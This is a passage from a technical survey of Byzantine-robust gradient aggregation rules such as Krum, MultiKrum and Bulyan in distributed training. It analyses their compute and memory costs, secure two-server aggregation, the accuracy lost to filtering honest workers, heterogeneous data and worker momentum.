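The larger saving comes from moving less data. Suppose a processor does 10¹³ operations a second and reads 10¹² bytes a second from memory. The 100 gradients take up 400 GB at four bytes per number. Averaging them takes 0.01 seconds of arithmetic and 0.4 seconds of reading. If the processor computes the distances one pair at a time, it reads 8 GB for each of 4,950 pairs, which takes about 40 seconds. A matrix product can instead load a block of coordinates from all 100 gradients once and use it for every pair. Reading then takes 0.4 seconds, and the arithmetic takes about one second.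 Computing the distances therefore takes only two or three times as long as averaging, although it needs 100 times as many operations. Graphics processors suit this method because their designers optimise them for matrix products.

The formula can lose precision when two gradients are long but close together. Suppose a computer keeps seven significant digits, about as many as standard 32-bit numbers, and two one-parameter gradients are 1,000 and 1,000.1. Their squares are 1,000,000 and 1,000,200.01, and the computer rounds the second to 1,000,200. The squares then add up to 2,000,200, which is also twice the product of the gradients, so the formula gives a squared distance of zero. Subtracting the gradients first and then squaring the difference would give the correct answer, 0.01.

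This error becomes serious when gradients are thousands of times longer than the distances between them, but noisy mini-batches make that unlikely. The server can reduce the error by using 64-bit numbers, or by first subtracting the previous round's output from every gradient, which leaves the distances unchanged.

Two other numerical problems can affect the distances. A 32-bit floating-point running total of ones stops growing at 16,777,216, because adding 1 no longer changes the rounded result. A server summing over a billion coordinates must therefore do so in smaller blocks, whichever formula it uses. A Byzantine worker can also send infinity as a coordinate. Subtracting it directly from a finite number correctly gives an infinite distance, but the matrix formula can produce infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Damaskinos and colleagues made their implementations accept such coordinates,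 which they consider crucial against malicious workers.

### Holding all the gradients at once

Memory may limit the server before arithmetic does. A server that averages can add each gradient to a running total as it arrives, so it needs little memory beyond the total, which takes 4 GB for a model with a billion parameters. A server that runs Krum can't choose a gradient until it has compared them all, so the simplest implementation stores every gradient. For 100 gradients, that takes 400 GB. With 70 billion parameters, it takes 28 TB.

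Splitting the server solves most of this problem, because a squared distance is a sum over coordinates. Ten trusted machines can each receive a tenth of every gradient (40 GB per machine) and compute that tenth's contribution to all 4,950 distances. They then exchange only these partial sums, which add up to the exact squared distances. Each machine can then average its own part of the selected gradients.

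A single machine could also process the gradients in blocks, discard each block after updating the distances, and have the selected workers send their gradients again. It would have to keep a cryptographic hash of each original gradient, because otherwise a Byzantine worker could send a harmless gradient for the comparison and a harmful one for the update. Resending nearly doubles the upload with MultiKrum, which selects most of the workers.

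### Bulyan without repeated distance calculations

The later version of Bulyan runs Krum n − 2f − 2 times, or 78 times with 100 workers and f = 10. Removing a gradient does not change the distances between the others, so the server can compute all 4,950 distances once and reuse them. Recomputing the distances among the remaining gradients for each selection would take about 165,000 distance computations, 33 times as many. El Mhamdi and colleagues use this reuse to prove that Bulyan takes O(n²d) time when it selects with Krum. *AGGREGATHOR* computes distances only for the first selection and updates the scores afterwards.

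Each removal reduces the number of neighbours in a score by one, so the update is simple:

- If the removed gradient was a neighbour of Vᵢ, the server subtracts its distance from the score of Vᵢ.
- If it was not a neighbour, the server subtracts the distance of Vᵢ's farthest neighbour.

The earlier seven-worker example of Bulyan has both cases. In the first selection, worker 3 had a score of 71. The server removed worker 7, a neighbour at a squared distance of 10, and the score fell to 61. In the third selection, worker 1 had a score of 109 (9 + 100). The server removed worker 4, which was not a neighbour, so it dropped the larger squared distance, 100, from the score and left 9.

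If the server sorts each gradient's distances once, this takes O(n² log n) operations for the sorting and O(n²) for all later updates. Neither term depends on d. Even a simpler program that adds up every score again after each removal needs only O(n³) operations, at most about a million in the example. The final step, which finds a median and the closest values in every coordinate, adds O(nd). The full cost is therefore

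O(n²d + n² log n + nd)

and the first term dominates for any large model. *AGGREGATHOR* reaches the same O(n²d), but by way of the expression nd + f · nd. For a fixed f that would grow only in proportion to n, which is impossible for a rule that computes every distance.

Multi-Bulyan, a variant of Bulyan that El-Mhamdi and colleagues introduced in 2019, does more computation in each selection. The server records the winner and also averages the gradients with the lowest scores. In each coordinate, it then takes the median of the winners, but the values it combines into a mean come from the averaged gradients. With 100 workers and f = 10, computing the averaged gradients adds about 3,900d operations, roughly a quarter of the number needed for the distances. Their pseudocode also stores one new vector per selection, which would take another 312 GB for a billion parameters. A server can avoid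 this by making all 78 selections first, since they depend only on the distances, and then processing the coordinates in blocks.

### The 2019 measurements

Damaskinos and colleagues timed MultiKrum and Bulyan with 19 workers and one server, none of them Byzantine, and f = 4. They trained a convolutional network with 1.75 million parameters on CIFAR-10, using only CPUs. Standard TensorFlow, which averages the gradients, took 3 minutes and 9 seconds to reach half of its final accuracy.

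| Rule | Extra time to the same accuracy | Aggregation's share of run time |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging in *AGGREGATHOR* | 7% | |
| MultiKrum | 19% | 27% |
| Bulyan | 43% | 52% |

Some of the extra time comes from the software, since *AGGREGATHOR* was 7 per cent slower than TensorFlow even when it averaged gradients. Compared with averaging in the same software, MultiKrum was about 11 per cent slower and Bulyan about 34 per cent slower. With 19 workers, MultiKrum needs 27 times as many operations as averaging, so these modest slowdowns confirm that most of the time in a round is spent on work other than combining gradients.

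Damaskinos and colleagues attribute all of the 19 and 43 per cent to computation, not to extra rounds caused by noisier updates. Their own figures make this doubtful. The shares in the table imply that everything except aggregation took about 164 seconds with MultiKrum and 130 seconds with Bulyan, although the workers had the same task in every round. The simplest explanation is that the two rules needed different numbers of rounds.

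The coordinate-wise median spent 35 per cent of its run time on aggregation, more than MultiKrum, even though its operation count grows only in proportion to n. Operation counts can thus be a poor guide to which of two rules is faster. Finding a median requires many comparisons whose results determine what the processor does next, while computing distances requires only long runs of identical arithmetic.

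With up to six workers, all the TensorFlow-based systems had the same throughput. With more workers, the systems using robust rules fell behind averaging. Bulyan scaled poorly with the small network. Both MultiKrum and Bulyan scaled better with ResNet-50, a much larger image classifier, because computing its gradients took much longer than comparing them. Draco, a system in which several workers compute the same gradients so that the server can correct errors, was at least ten times slower than the rest.

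Robust aggregation can also save time on a poor network. The server can accept damaged gradients over a fast but unreliable protocol, because the rule treats them as Byzantine. When Damaskinos and colleagues dropped 10 per cent of packets, *AGGREGATHOR* reached 30 per cent accuracy more than six times as fast as TensorFlow, which resends lost packets. But they used unreliable links for eight of the 19 workers, the most that MultiKrum can tolerate, so the guarantee would not have covered an additional, malicious worker.

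### Graphics processors and larger systems

In *Garfield*, Guerraoui, Guirguis and colleagues (2020) present a library that runs these rules on GPUs with either TensorFlow or PyTorch. They first timed aggregation alone, with ten million parameters and the gradients already in GPU memory. The time for MultiKrum and Bulyan grew with the square of n, the number of gradients, as the theory predicts. The time for averaging was about 8 milliseconds for fewer than 15 gradients and then grew linearly. With 17 gradients, the time for every rule grew in proportion to d, the number of parameters.

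They also rewrote the median so that the processor rarely has to switch between different instructions, and its running time stayed close to that of averaging. The median's poor result in 2019 therefore came largely from hardware and programming, but the running time of the pairwise rules still grew with the square of the number of gradients.

The differences in full training runs were much larger than in 2019. With one trusted server and no attackers, robust training slowed the system by 69 to 492 per cent on CPUs, depending on the model, and by 5 to 219 per cent on GPUs. Guerraoui and colleagues found that, for ResNet-50 on CPUs, communication made up more than 75 per cent of the overhead and robust aggregation less than 11 per cent.

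Most of this communication time comes from the library rather than the aggregation rules. With a single server, each worker sends one gradient per round whether the server averages or runs MultiKrum. *Garfield* replaces TensorFlow's optimised network code with its own and has to convert each gradient to another format before sending it. Guerraoui and colleagues found that this conversion took noticeable time. The breakdown still shows that computing distances faster would have saved little time in that system.

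Raising f, the number of Byzantine workers the server allows for, increased throughput in *AGGREGATHOR*, because MultiKrum then averages fewer gradients and Bulyan makes fewer selections, but it made almost no difference in *Garfield*. The computation needed for the distances does not depend on f, so any effect has to come from the later steps.

Without a central server, each of the n machines has to collect and compare the gradients itself, so the total number of distance operations grows with n³. Guerraoui and colleagues measured communication time that grew with n² in their decentralised system, which did not scale.

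### Cheaper approximations

Random projection shortens the gradients before the server compares them, so each comparison takes less computation. The server multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers, which roughly preserves the distances between gradients. A 1984 result by Johnson and Lindenstrauss implies that about 4,000 numbers per gradient are enough to keep all squared distances among 100 gradients within 10 per cent of their true values. But multiplying by a full random matrix takes 8,000 operations per coordinate of every gradient, more than 50 times as many as computing the exact distances.

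A sparse projection avoids this. The server multiplies each coordinate by a random sign and adds the result to one of, say, 10,000 totals, also chosen at random. This takes about two operations per coordinate, so shortening all the gradients takes about twice as much computation as averaging them. The typical error in a squared distance is at most about 1.4 per cent.

Krum's guarantee weakens only slightly. If every estimated squared distance is within 10 per cent of the true one, the winner's true score can be at most 1.1/0.9, or about 1.22, times the bound used earlier. The constant 6 in the bound on ‖Krum − V̄‖² then rises to about 6.9. However, the server must choose the random signs and totals after the gradients arrive. An attacker who knows them in advance can add a huge error that cancels out in every total, so the server would not detect it. The server must also shorten the gradients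 itself, because a Byzantine worker could send a short list that does not match its gradient.

Measuring distances on a random sample of coordinates is simpler but much less safe. If the server samples 1 per cent of the coordinates, it misses an error in a single coordinate in 99 per cent of rounds, and in those rounds the attacker can make the error as large as they like. Dim-Krum instead uses the coordinates in which two gradients differ most, but this saves no arithmetic because the server must first compute all the differences.

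Bucketing, which averages small random groups of gradients before running Krum, also reduces the number of comparisons. With 100 workers in groups of four, there are 25 averages and 300 pairs to compare. The total computation falls from about 150 times that of plain averaging to about ten times.

Averaging gradients in groups lowers the limit on f, because one Byzantine worker can spoil a whole group's average. Krum needs at least 2f + 3 inputs, so with 25 averages it can tolerate 11 Byzantine workers instead of 48. Groups of five leave 20 averages, and ten Byzantine workers could spoil half of them. Nearest-neighbour mixing, which averages each gradient with those closest to it, does not reduce the computation, because the server must still calculate every pairwise distance to find the neighbours.

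The server could also run Krum separately within random groups and combine the selected gradients. Five groups of 20 workers have 950 pairs in total, about a fifth of the number among all 100 workers. Krum can tolerate up to eight Byzantine workers in a group of 20. If ten of the 100 workers are Byzantine, a random division puts more than eight of them in one group about four times in a million. If 30 are Byzantine, at least one group exceeds the limit in roughly 40 per cent of rounds, although Krum on all 100 gradients could tolerate them. Comparing each gradient with a random sample of others has the same weakness, because some honest gradients will be compared with too many Byzantine ones.

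### When the server may not see the gradients

A gradient can reveal information about the data a worker used to compute it. Many federated systems therefore use secure aggregation, in which workers add random masks to their gradients that cancel out in the sum. The server learns only the sum, which is enough for averaging, but Krum needs the distance between each pair of gradients.

He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2020), in *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning*, propose two servers that follow the protocol and do not share information with each other. Each worker splits its gradient into two random-looking parts that add up to the original, and sends one part to each server. The servers can subtract gradients by subtracting their parts separately. To compute a distance, they must also square the differences, which requires random numbers prepared in advance.

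Suppose the difference in one coordinate is 3, split into 10 and −7. The servers also hold parts of three prepared numbers, a = 5, b = 2 and their product c = 10, but neither server knows a, b or c. They exchange enough to learn 3 − a = −2 and 3 − b = 1, which do not reveal the 3 because a and b are random. The square equals

c + (−2) · b + 1 · a + (−2) · 1 = 10 − 4 + 5 − 2 = 9

Each server can compute its part of this sum from its parts of a, b and c. After both servers add up all the coordinates, one receives the other's part and recovers the distance. It runs Krum or MultiKrum on the distances, and the other server receives only the resulting weighted sum of gradients. Apart from rounding, the output is the same as without secrecy.

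The traffic between the servers grows with the number of pairs of gradients, because for every pair each server sends two masked lists of d numbers to the other. With 100 workers and a billion parameters, this comes to about 40 TB in each direction per round. According to He and colleagues, the overhead is less than a factor of two and the cost is linear in the number of workers, but this is true only of the workers' uploads, since each worker sends two parts instead of one gradient.

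Their test could not show this growth because it simulated only five workers on one laptop, with a model of 1.2 million parameters. They adjusted the results for links of 100 megabits a second from the workers and one gigabit a second between the servers, and found that robustness added moderate overhead. Five workers form ten pairs, and at those speeds the servers' exchange takes about 0.8 seconds, the same as a worker's upload. With 100 workers, the upload would still take about 0.8 seconds if each worker had its own link, but the servers' exchange would take more than six minutes.

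The servers can use the matrix product to reduce this traffic. They mask each gradient once, instead of masking every difference, and compute parts of all the inner products together using a prepared random matrix and its product with itself. Each server then sends n masked gradients, or 400 GB instead of 40 TB in the large example, though the arithmetic still grows with n².

The protocol also leaks some information. One server learns every distance, so it knows which workers have similar gradients. He and colleagues consider this a minor leak in high dimensions, because a distance does not identify the coordinates in which two gradients differ. Krum can cause a larger leak, because the protocol makes the aggregated gradient public, and with Krum this is one worker's complete gradient. The workers and the other server cannot tell whose gradient it is, but the server that ran Krum knows which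 worker sent it. MultiKrum with a large m protects the workers better, because the public result is an average of many gradients.

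## What filtering loses when every worker is honest

Filtering takes computing time and throws away honest work. The lost work is easiest to measure when nobody attacks and all n workers draw their examples independently from the same data, so that their gradients differ only by chance.

### What averaging gains

Write each worker's gradient as Vᵢ = g + εᵢ, where g is the true gradient and εᵢ is the worker's error. The error is zero on average, and its expected squared length is dσ². The average of n gradients has the error (ε₁ + … + εₙ)/n. Squaring its length gives n terms of the form ‖εᵢ‖² and many cross terms ⟨εᵢ, εⱼ⟩. The workers drew their examples independently, so the cross terms are zero on average, and

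E‖average − g‖² = n · dσ² / n² = dσ²/n

With 19 workers, averaging divides the variance by 19 and the typical error by √19, or about 4.4. A single worker would need a mini-batch 19 times as large to do as well.

Krum returns one gradient, so in a large model its error stays close to that of a single worker, however many workers take part. With n = 19 honest workers and a tolerance of f = 4 Byzantine ones, it discards 18 honest gradients in every round. MultiKrum can average up to 13 under the 2019 limit, m ≤ n − f − 2, which leaves six discarded. Four of these are excluded in case four workers are Byzantine, and the other two because the 2019 proof requires a margin that the 2026 proof does not.

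### The √(m/n) slowdown

In the usual convergence bounds for SGD, the error due to noise after T rounds of averaging m gradients is of order 1/√(mT). Damaskinos and colleagues use this in a one-line proof that, without attackers, MultiKrum should be about √(m/n) times as fast as plain averaging, since it averages m honest gradients instead of n. With 19 workers and f = 4, the ratio is 0.83 for MultiKrum with m = 13 and 0.23 for Krum. For Bulyan, they set m to the number of selected gradients, n − 2f − 2 = 9, which gives 0.69.

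These ratios compare errors after the same number of rounds. A slowdown normally means how many times more rounds are needed to reach the same error, which is a larger ratio. If averaging all n gradients reaches some error in T₀ rounds, a server using m gradients reaches it in T rounds, where mT = nT₀, so it takes n/m times as many. That is 1.5 times as many for 13 gradients, 2.1 times for nine and 19 times for one. Damaskinos and colleagues describe 1/√m as the number of steps needed to converge, which confuses the two measures. The Inception experiment by Chen and colleagues supports n/m, since halving the number of gradients multiplied the rounds by 1.8, which is closer to 2 than to √2.

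Both ratios apply only while noise limits progress. Early in training, the true gradient is often large compared with the noise, so extra gradients help little.

### When selecting resembles random sampling

The one-line proof also assumes that the m selected gradients are as good as m gradients picked at random. Krum scores depend on the gradients' values, so this needs a reason. The squared distance between two honest gradients is

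‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖² = ‖εᵢ‖² + ‖εⱼ‖² − 2⟨εᵢ, εⱼ⟩

Suppose the noise is normally distributed and independent across all d coordinates, with the same standard deviation σ in each. When d is large, every error has a squared length close to dσ², and the inner product of two errors is tiny by comparison. The squared distances between gradients are then all close to 2dσ². In a network with 1.75 million parameters, the size used in *AGGREGATHOR*, they would typically vary by only 0.1 per cent. The scores are therefore nearly equal, so a low score is almost no evidence that a gradient is close to g, and choosing by score is much like sampling at random.

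Real gradient noise is less even because many coordinates tend to vary together, leaving fewer independent directions. With 100 equally noisy directions, the squared distances vary by about 14 per cent, and the choice of gradients starts to affect the average. If the noise is symmetric, selection helps because the lowest-scoring gradients are near the centre, so their average is more accurate than a random sample's. The √(m/n) estimate is then too pessimistic.

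Selection can do serious harm when the noise is skewed. In the earlier example, each honest gradient is 0 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1, so the true gradient is 1. With seven honest workers and f = 2, Krum returns 0 in 99.7 per cent of rounds and its expected output is about 0.03, so the model hardly moves. More rounds do not correct this, because the error is a bias and does not cancel out over time.

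Something similar can happen in a large model when a few mini-batches contain rare, informative examples. Their gradients lie far from the rest, so the server keeps discarding them. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, gave realistic examples in which robust aggregation rules fail to converge even without attackers.

### Krum's worst case without attackers

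The robustness coefficient κ*, the worst-case squared error relative to the honest variance v, also applies when every worker is honest (f = 0). Averaging then has κ* = 0, because its output is the honest mean. For Krum, the lower bound that Bareilles and colleagues proved in 2026 becomes (n − 2)/(n + 2) if n is even and (n − 1)/(n + 1) if n is odd.

With 19 workers, the odd case gives 18/20 = 0.9. Suppose nine workers send 1 and ten send 0. Krum returns 0, because each 0 matches nine other gradients and each 1 matches only eight. The mean is 9/19, so Krum's squared error is 81/361. The variance is 90/361, so the ratio of squared error to variance is 0.9. Krum also returns 0 if the server sets f = 4.

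That example needs only one parameter, and a model with more parameters allows a slightly worse example. Three gradients at the corners of an equilateral triangle are all equally far from their mean, so whichever one Krum returns, its squared error is v. In n − 1 or more dimensions, n gradients can also all be the same distance apart, so κ* is at least 1. For the score used in the 2026 paper, κ* is exactly 1. With f = 0, that score covers all the gradients, so Krum returns the one nearest the mean. Its squared distance from the mean cannot exceed the average squared distance, v.

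In high dimensions, Krum comes close to this worst case in almost every round if the gradients' errors are independent and equal in size. The honest gradients are then nearly the same distance from one another, so Krum's squared error is close to v. MultiKrum with m = 13 has a much smaller error. For 19 gradients at equal distances from one another, the squared distance from its output to the mean of all 19 is 6v/(13 · 18), or 2.6 per cent of v.

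### How much Bulyan keeps

With 39 workers and f = 9, the 2018 version of Bulyan selects 21 gradients and averages three values in each coordinate. It uses more than 3/39 of the information, because the server needs all 21 selected values to find the median. Moving a value from one side of the median to the other changes which value is in the middle.

The average of three values picked at random has a variance of σ²/3. For normally distributed noise, the median of 21 values has a variance of about 0.073σ², less than a quarter of that. Averaging the median with the two values closest to it raises the variance slightly, to about 0.08σ². When the median is too high, the ten values above it are closer together than the ten below, so its closest neighbours are more often too high as well.

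A server would get a variance of 0.08σ² by averaging about 12 gradients. If selection resembles random sampling, Bulyan therefore keeps about 12/39 of the information, or 31 per cent. The later version, which takes the median of 19 selected gradients, gives almost the same result.

The same calculation lowers the estimate of 0.69 for Bulyan in the 19-worker system. That ratio treats Bulyan's output as an average of nine gradients, but with f = 4 the output is their coordinate-wise median, which is about as noisy as an average of six. The median of all 19 gradients is about as noisy as an average of 12, so Damaskinos and colleagues are wrong to say that the ordinary coordinate-wise median "uses only one gradient".

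| Rule, with n = 19 and f = 4 | Equivalent number of averaged gradients | Square root of its share of 19 | Rounds needed, relative to averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 19 | 1 | 1 |
| MultiKrum, m = 13 | 13 | 0.83 | 1.5 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 12 | 0.81 | 1.5 |
| Bulyan | 6 | 0.56 | 3.2 |
| Krum | 1 | 0.23 | 19 |

The table assumes that the noise is normally distributed, that gradients are selected more or less at random, and that noise is what limits training. The median does better relative to the mean when the noise has heavier tails. For Laplace noise, which produces large errors more often than normal noise does, the median of many values has about half the variance of their mean.

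### Experiments without attackers

In the 2017 conference paper on Krum, honest workers used mini-batches of 3 examples, which makes the loss from using only one gradient easy to see. In the published NIPS reviews, the third reviewer wrote that Krum "lags far behind simple averaging" when no worker is Byzantine. The paper's batch-size comparison showed the gap between Krum and averaging narrowing as mini-batches grew, which supports larger mini-batches as a remedy. But the comparison covered only early training, when additional gradients matter least.

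The paper also tested MultiKrum, but only with m = n − f. The second reviewer asked for other values of m at the same f, which would have shown the trade-off between speed and resilience directly. Without attackers, the variance calculation predicts that each added gradient reduces the variance by less. Averaging two gradients instead of one halves it, while averaging 13 instead of 12 reduces it by only 8 per cent.

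El Mhamdi and colleagues compared Bulyan's accuracy with that of averaging, using 39 honest workers and f set to 9. They measured accuracy after 250 rounds on MNIST and 350 on CIFAR-10, with various mini-batch sizes. The gap became small at about 24 images per worker on MNIST and 36 on CIFAR-10. They conclude that Bulyan slows training only slightly when the batch size is reasonable.

At 24 images per worker, averaging uses 936 images in each round, and Bulyan's output is equivalent to an average over about 290. If 290 images are enough to match 936, averaging over 12 workers should have done about as well as averaging over 39. The result therefore reflects the task as much as Bulyan, since most of the workers were adding little. The CIFAR-10 comparison also stopped at 350 rounds, although the attack tests on the same data ran for 1,000, so it may miss a gap that opens later.

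Damaskinos and colleagues trained with 19 honest workers and f = 4. With mini-batches of 250 images, the coordinate-wise median needed no more rounds than ordinary TensorFlow, but with mini-batches of 20 it never reached the same accuracy. They report that MultiKrum and Bulyan did not need larger mini-batches to match the final accuracy of averaging.

The median of 19 gradients and MultiKrum with m = 13 reduce variance by almost the same amount, but only the median failed, so bias is a more likely cause than variance alone. Suppose one image in a hundred has a gradient of 100 in some coordinate and the rest have 0, so the true mean is 1. About 82 per cent of 20-image mini-batches contain no such image, so the median is 0 in nearly every round. A typical mini-batch of 250 contains two or three of them, and the median is usually 0.8 or 1.2.

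Bulyan also takes medians, so by this argument it should have struggled too. But Damaskinos and colleagues built their implementation on MultiKrum. If it takes medians of averaged gradients, as Multi-Bulyan partly does, those averages would be much less skewed.

Another test without attackers compared f = 1 with f = 4. With the higher f, accuracy rose slightly more slowly over elapsed time for MultiKrum and slightly faster for Bulyan. At f = 4 Bulyan selects nine gradients instead of 15, which adds noise but saves computation, and the time saved outweighed the extra noise. Both effects were smaller with 20-image mini-batches than with 250-image ones. If noise were the main factor, smaller mini-batches should have made the effect of f larger, so these timings are weak evidence of how much accuracy is lost to filtering per round.

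### Larger mini-batches

Blanchard and colleagues recommend larger mini-batches to meet the condition in their theorem. Larger mini-batches also make the loss from filtering less noticeable, but the work behind the discarded gradients is still wasted. To match the variance of averaging with 20 images per worker, MultiKrum with m = 13 needs about 29 per worker, and Krum needs 380. All 19 workers together process 380 images when averaging, so Krum gains nothing from distributing the work.

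Larger mini-batches help because training eventually stops being limited by noise. A simple model makes this easier to see. Let M be the number of examples that the server's output is worth in each round. Suppose training takes R · (1 + N/M) rounds, where R is the number needed with exact gradients and N measures the noise. For N = 1,000, 19 workers and f = 4, the model gives these numbers of rounds, as multiples of R:

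| Rule | 20 images per worker | 250 images per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| MultiKrum, m = 13 | 4.8 | 1.3 |
| Bulyan | 9.3 | 1.7 |
| Krum | 51 | 5 |

With mini-batches of 20 images, MultiKrum needs 33 per cent more rounds than averaging. With 250 images it needs only 8 per cent more, although it still discards six of the 19 gradients. The larger mini-batches take 12.5 times as much computation per round, but averaging needs a third as many rounds, so its total computation roughly quadruples. This is a poor use of the workers unless computation is plentiful or communication is slow. For Krum, the number of rounds falls by a factor of ten, so total computation rises by only about a quarter.

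Larger mini-batches also reduce skew. In the example where the median was usually 0 with mini-batches of 20 images, increasing the size to 250 removed most of the bias. This may be the most important benefit of larger mini-batches, since running more rounds cannot remove bias.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, who invented Krum, claim another method in their 2020 patent application, *Byzantine Tolerant Gradient Descent For Distributed Machine Learning With Adversaries*. The server averages all the gradients with probability p and otherwise uses Krum, and p falls from round to round. When every worker is honest, the averaging rounds use gradients that Krum would have discarded. But most of those rounds come early, when gradients are long compared with the noise and averaging helps least. They are also unprotected, and in the 2018 MNIST experiment a brief attack at the start was enough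 to ruin Krum's model. The application also claims choosing m to balance speed against resilience, which is much safer because the server then filters in every round.

### Momentum kept by each worker

A worker can also reduce its noise by reusing its earlier gradients. In round t, worker i computes a gradient Vᵢ(t) as usual but sends a running average of its gradients, its momentum:

Mᵢ(t) = β · Mᵢ(t − 1) + (1 − β) · Vᵢ(t)

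The number β lies between 0 and 1, and a higher β gives more weight to past gradients. If the model's parameters change slowly enough for the true gradient to stay nearly constant, the variance of Mᵢ settles at (1 − β)/(1 + β) times that of a single gradient. For β = 0.9 the factor is 1/19, the same reduction as from a mini-batch 19 times as large, and the worker computes no extra gradients.

Momentum reduces the error in a single round by more than it reduces the error over a whole training run. A worker's momentum changes only slightly between rounds, so its errors repeat. If the server always chose the same worker, that worker's errors would add up over many rounds to the same total as without momentum, and the model would still learn from only one worker's data.

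Momentum recovers discarded work when the server switches between workers. A gradient that Krum discards now remains in its worker's running average and still affects the model if Krum chooses that worker soon afterwards. Suppose Krum chose a worker at random in every round. The variance that builds up per round in each coordinate would then be

σ² · (1 − β + 2β/n) / (1 + β)

With β = 0.9 and 19 workers, this variance is about 0.10σ², roughly the same as from averaging ten workers' gradients in every round. As β approaches 1, the variance approaches σ²/n, the same as from averaging all n workers' gradients.

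Krum probably recovers less than this, because momentum changes slowly and the same worker is likely to have the lowest score for several rounds. If the server typically chose the same worker for ten rounds in a row, the variance would be about 0.53σ², roughly the same as averaging two workers' gradients. MultiKrum has less to gain because it already uses most of the gradients. Applying momentum at the server, to Krum's output, would not recover discarded gradients, since they never reach the server's running average.

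Most of the experimental evidence comes from training under attack. *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2021) tested worker momentum in 736 configurations, with two attacks and six defences. Such tests are only indirect evidence of what filtering loses when every worker is honest, because a defence can resist an attack better without using more of the honest gradients.

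Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved in the same year that worker momentum can make training converge even when attackers coordinate small errors across many rounds. Their proof uses a rule whose error falls to zero as the share of Byzantine workers does, so the rule keeps the full benefit of averaging when there are no attackers. Krum lacks this property because its κ* is still about 1 at f = 0.

Worker momentum has since become a standard part of convergence proofs. Farhadkhani and colleagues built their 2022 framework on it, and *Fixing by Mixing* used it in 2023 for training with noisy gradients. In the 2023 analysis, the noise term grows roughly with κ + 1/(n − f). With Krum, κ is at least about 1, so adding workers barely improves the guarantee. MultiKrum with m = n − f has a much smaller κ* when f is a small share of n, so its noise term is much smaller too. Its guarantee is still weaker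 than averaging's because it has to cover f possible attackers, even when there are none.

These proofs let β approach 1 as training gets longer, so that the noise keeps shrinking. In practice, old gradients limit how close to 1 β can be. With β = 0.99, a worker's momentum reflects roughly the last 100 rounds, and if the model has moved far in that time, many of those gradients are out of date. The server can lower the learning rate to keep them relevant, but then the model takes longer to train.

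## Honest workers with different data, and the choice of f

The results so far assume that honest workers draw their examples from the same data. In federated learning they don't, because each worker keeps its own. One hospital may treat mostly older patients and another mostly children, so their gradients would differ even if each computed its gradient over all its records.

Write gᵢ for the exact gradient on worker i's own data and ḡ for the average of these exact gradients over the honest workers. Then

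Vᵢ − ḡ = (Vᵢ − gᵢ) + (gᵢ − ḡ)

The first part is sampling noise, which halves when the mini-batch is four times as large. The second part comes from differences between the workers' data and does not depend on the mini-batch size. Its average squared length is at most G², the constant in the earlier convergence bound for exact gradients.

### An honest minority

Suppose ten honest workers train a model with one parameter. Eight send 0, two send 1, and the server has set f = 2, so each Krum score uses the six nearest neighbours. A worker that sent 0 has seven others at distance 0, so its score is 0. A worker that sent 1 has one neighbour at distance 0 and five at distance 1, so its score is 5. Krum returns 0. MultiKrum averages six 0s with m = 6, the 2019 limit, and all eight with m = 8, the 2026 limit. Both averages are 0, but the honest mean is 0.2.

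Suppose that x = 0 fits the data of eight workers best and x = 1 fits the data of the other two. Each worker's loss is half the squared distance from x to its best-fitting value, so the eight workers send the gradient x and the other two send x − 1. Krum returns x in every round, so the minority's data have no influence on the model, which settles at 0. With averaging, it would settle at 0.2. Compared with averaging, Krum lowers the loss for each majority worker from 0.02 to 0 and raises it for each minority worker from 0.32 to 0.5.

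Larger mini-batches make this worse by reducing the noise that sometimes brings a minority worker's gradient close enough to the others to be chosen. The two groups then separate cleanly, and the server rejects the same workers every round. Worker momentum has the same drawback, since it recovers discarded gradients only if the server sometimes chooses the workers that sent them.

Krum also does badly when the workers form two groups of nearly equal size, as in the earlier examples of its worst case.

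### Training on data split by class

In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi tested Krum and other rules on MNIST with 20 workers and no attackers. They reduced the data set so that each digit had only a fraction as many images as the one before. They gave every worker a similar mix of digits in some runs and split the images among the workers by digit in others. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

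| Rule | Similar data | Data split by digit |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 98.79 | 98.75 |
| Krum | 97.95 | 89.90 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.72 | 80.36 |
| Geometric median | 98.62 | 82.60 |

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients. When the data were split, averaging lost almost nothing, while Krum lost eight points and its results varied widely between runs.

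The eight-point loss is more serious than it looks, because according to Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, accuracies below 90 per cent correspond to learning only the two or three most common digits. That is possible only if the digits are as unevenly represented in the test images as in the training images. For example, if each digit had half as many images as the one before, a model that recognised the three most common digits perfectly and no others would score about 88 per cent.

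They also designed an attack for such data, called mimic, in which every Byzantine worker copies the same honest worker. The server cannot filter out the copies without filtering out the original. With five Byzantine workers among 25 and balanced data split by digit, Krum's accuracy fell to 37.3 per cent, while averaging reached 92.7 per cent. When the workers had similar data, Krum reached 90.4 per cent under the same attack, because the copied worker's gradient was then a fair estimate for all the honest workers.

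Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning*, trained on MNIST with ten clients, one of which reversed its gradients. When each client held images of at most two digits, neither Krum nor MultiKrum exceeded 50 per cent accuracy, although both did well when the clients' data were similar. They attribute this to the small number of gradients that the rules average. They set m = 3, so MultiKrum averaged gradients from three clients each round, which together covered at most six of the ten digits. MultiKrum could have averaged nine gradients, so the test shows a weakness of small m more than of MultiKrum in general.

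### Averaging random groups first

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi propose bucketing as a remedy. In each round the server shuffles the gradients, divides them into groups of s, averages each group, and runs Krum or another rule on the averages. The rule then receives a minority worker's gradient as part of an average.

Averaging gradients in groups of s divides the expected squared distance between two clean inputs by s, but it can multiply the share of contaminated inputs by s. The proof for Krum requires that fewer than a quarter of the averages be contaminated, so f limits the group size. If f is 5 per cent of the workers, the server can use groups of four. At 10 per cent it can use pairs, and at 12.5 per cent or more it cannot group gradients at all. If f = 0, it can put all the gradients in one group, which gives the plain average.

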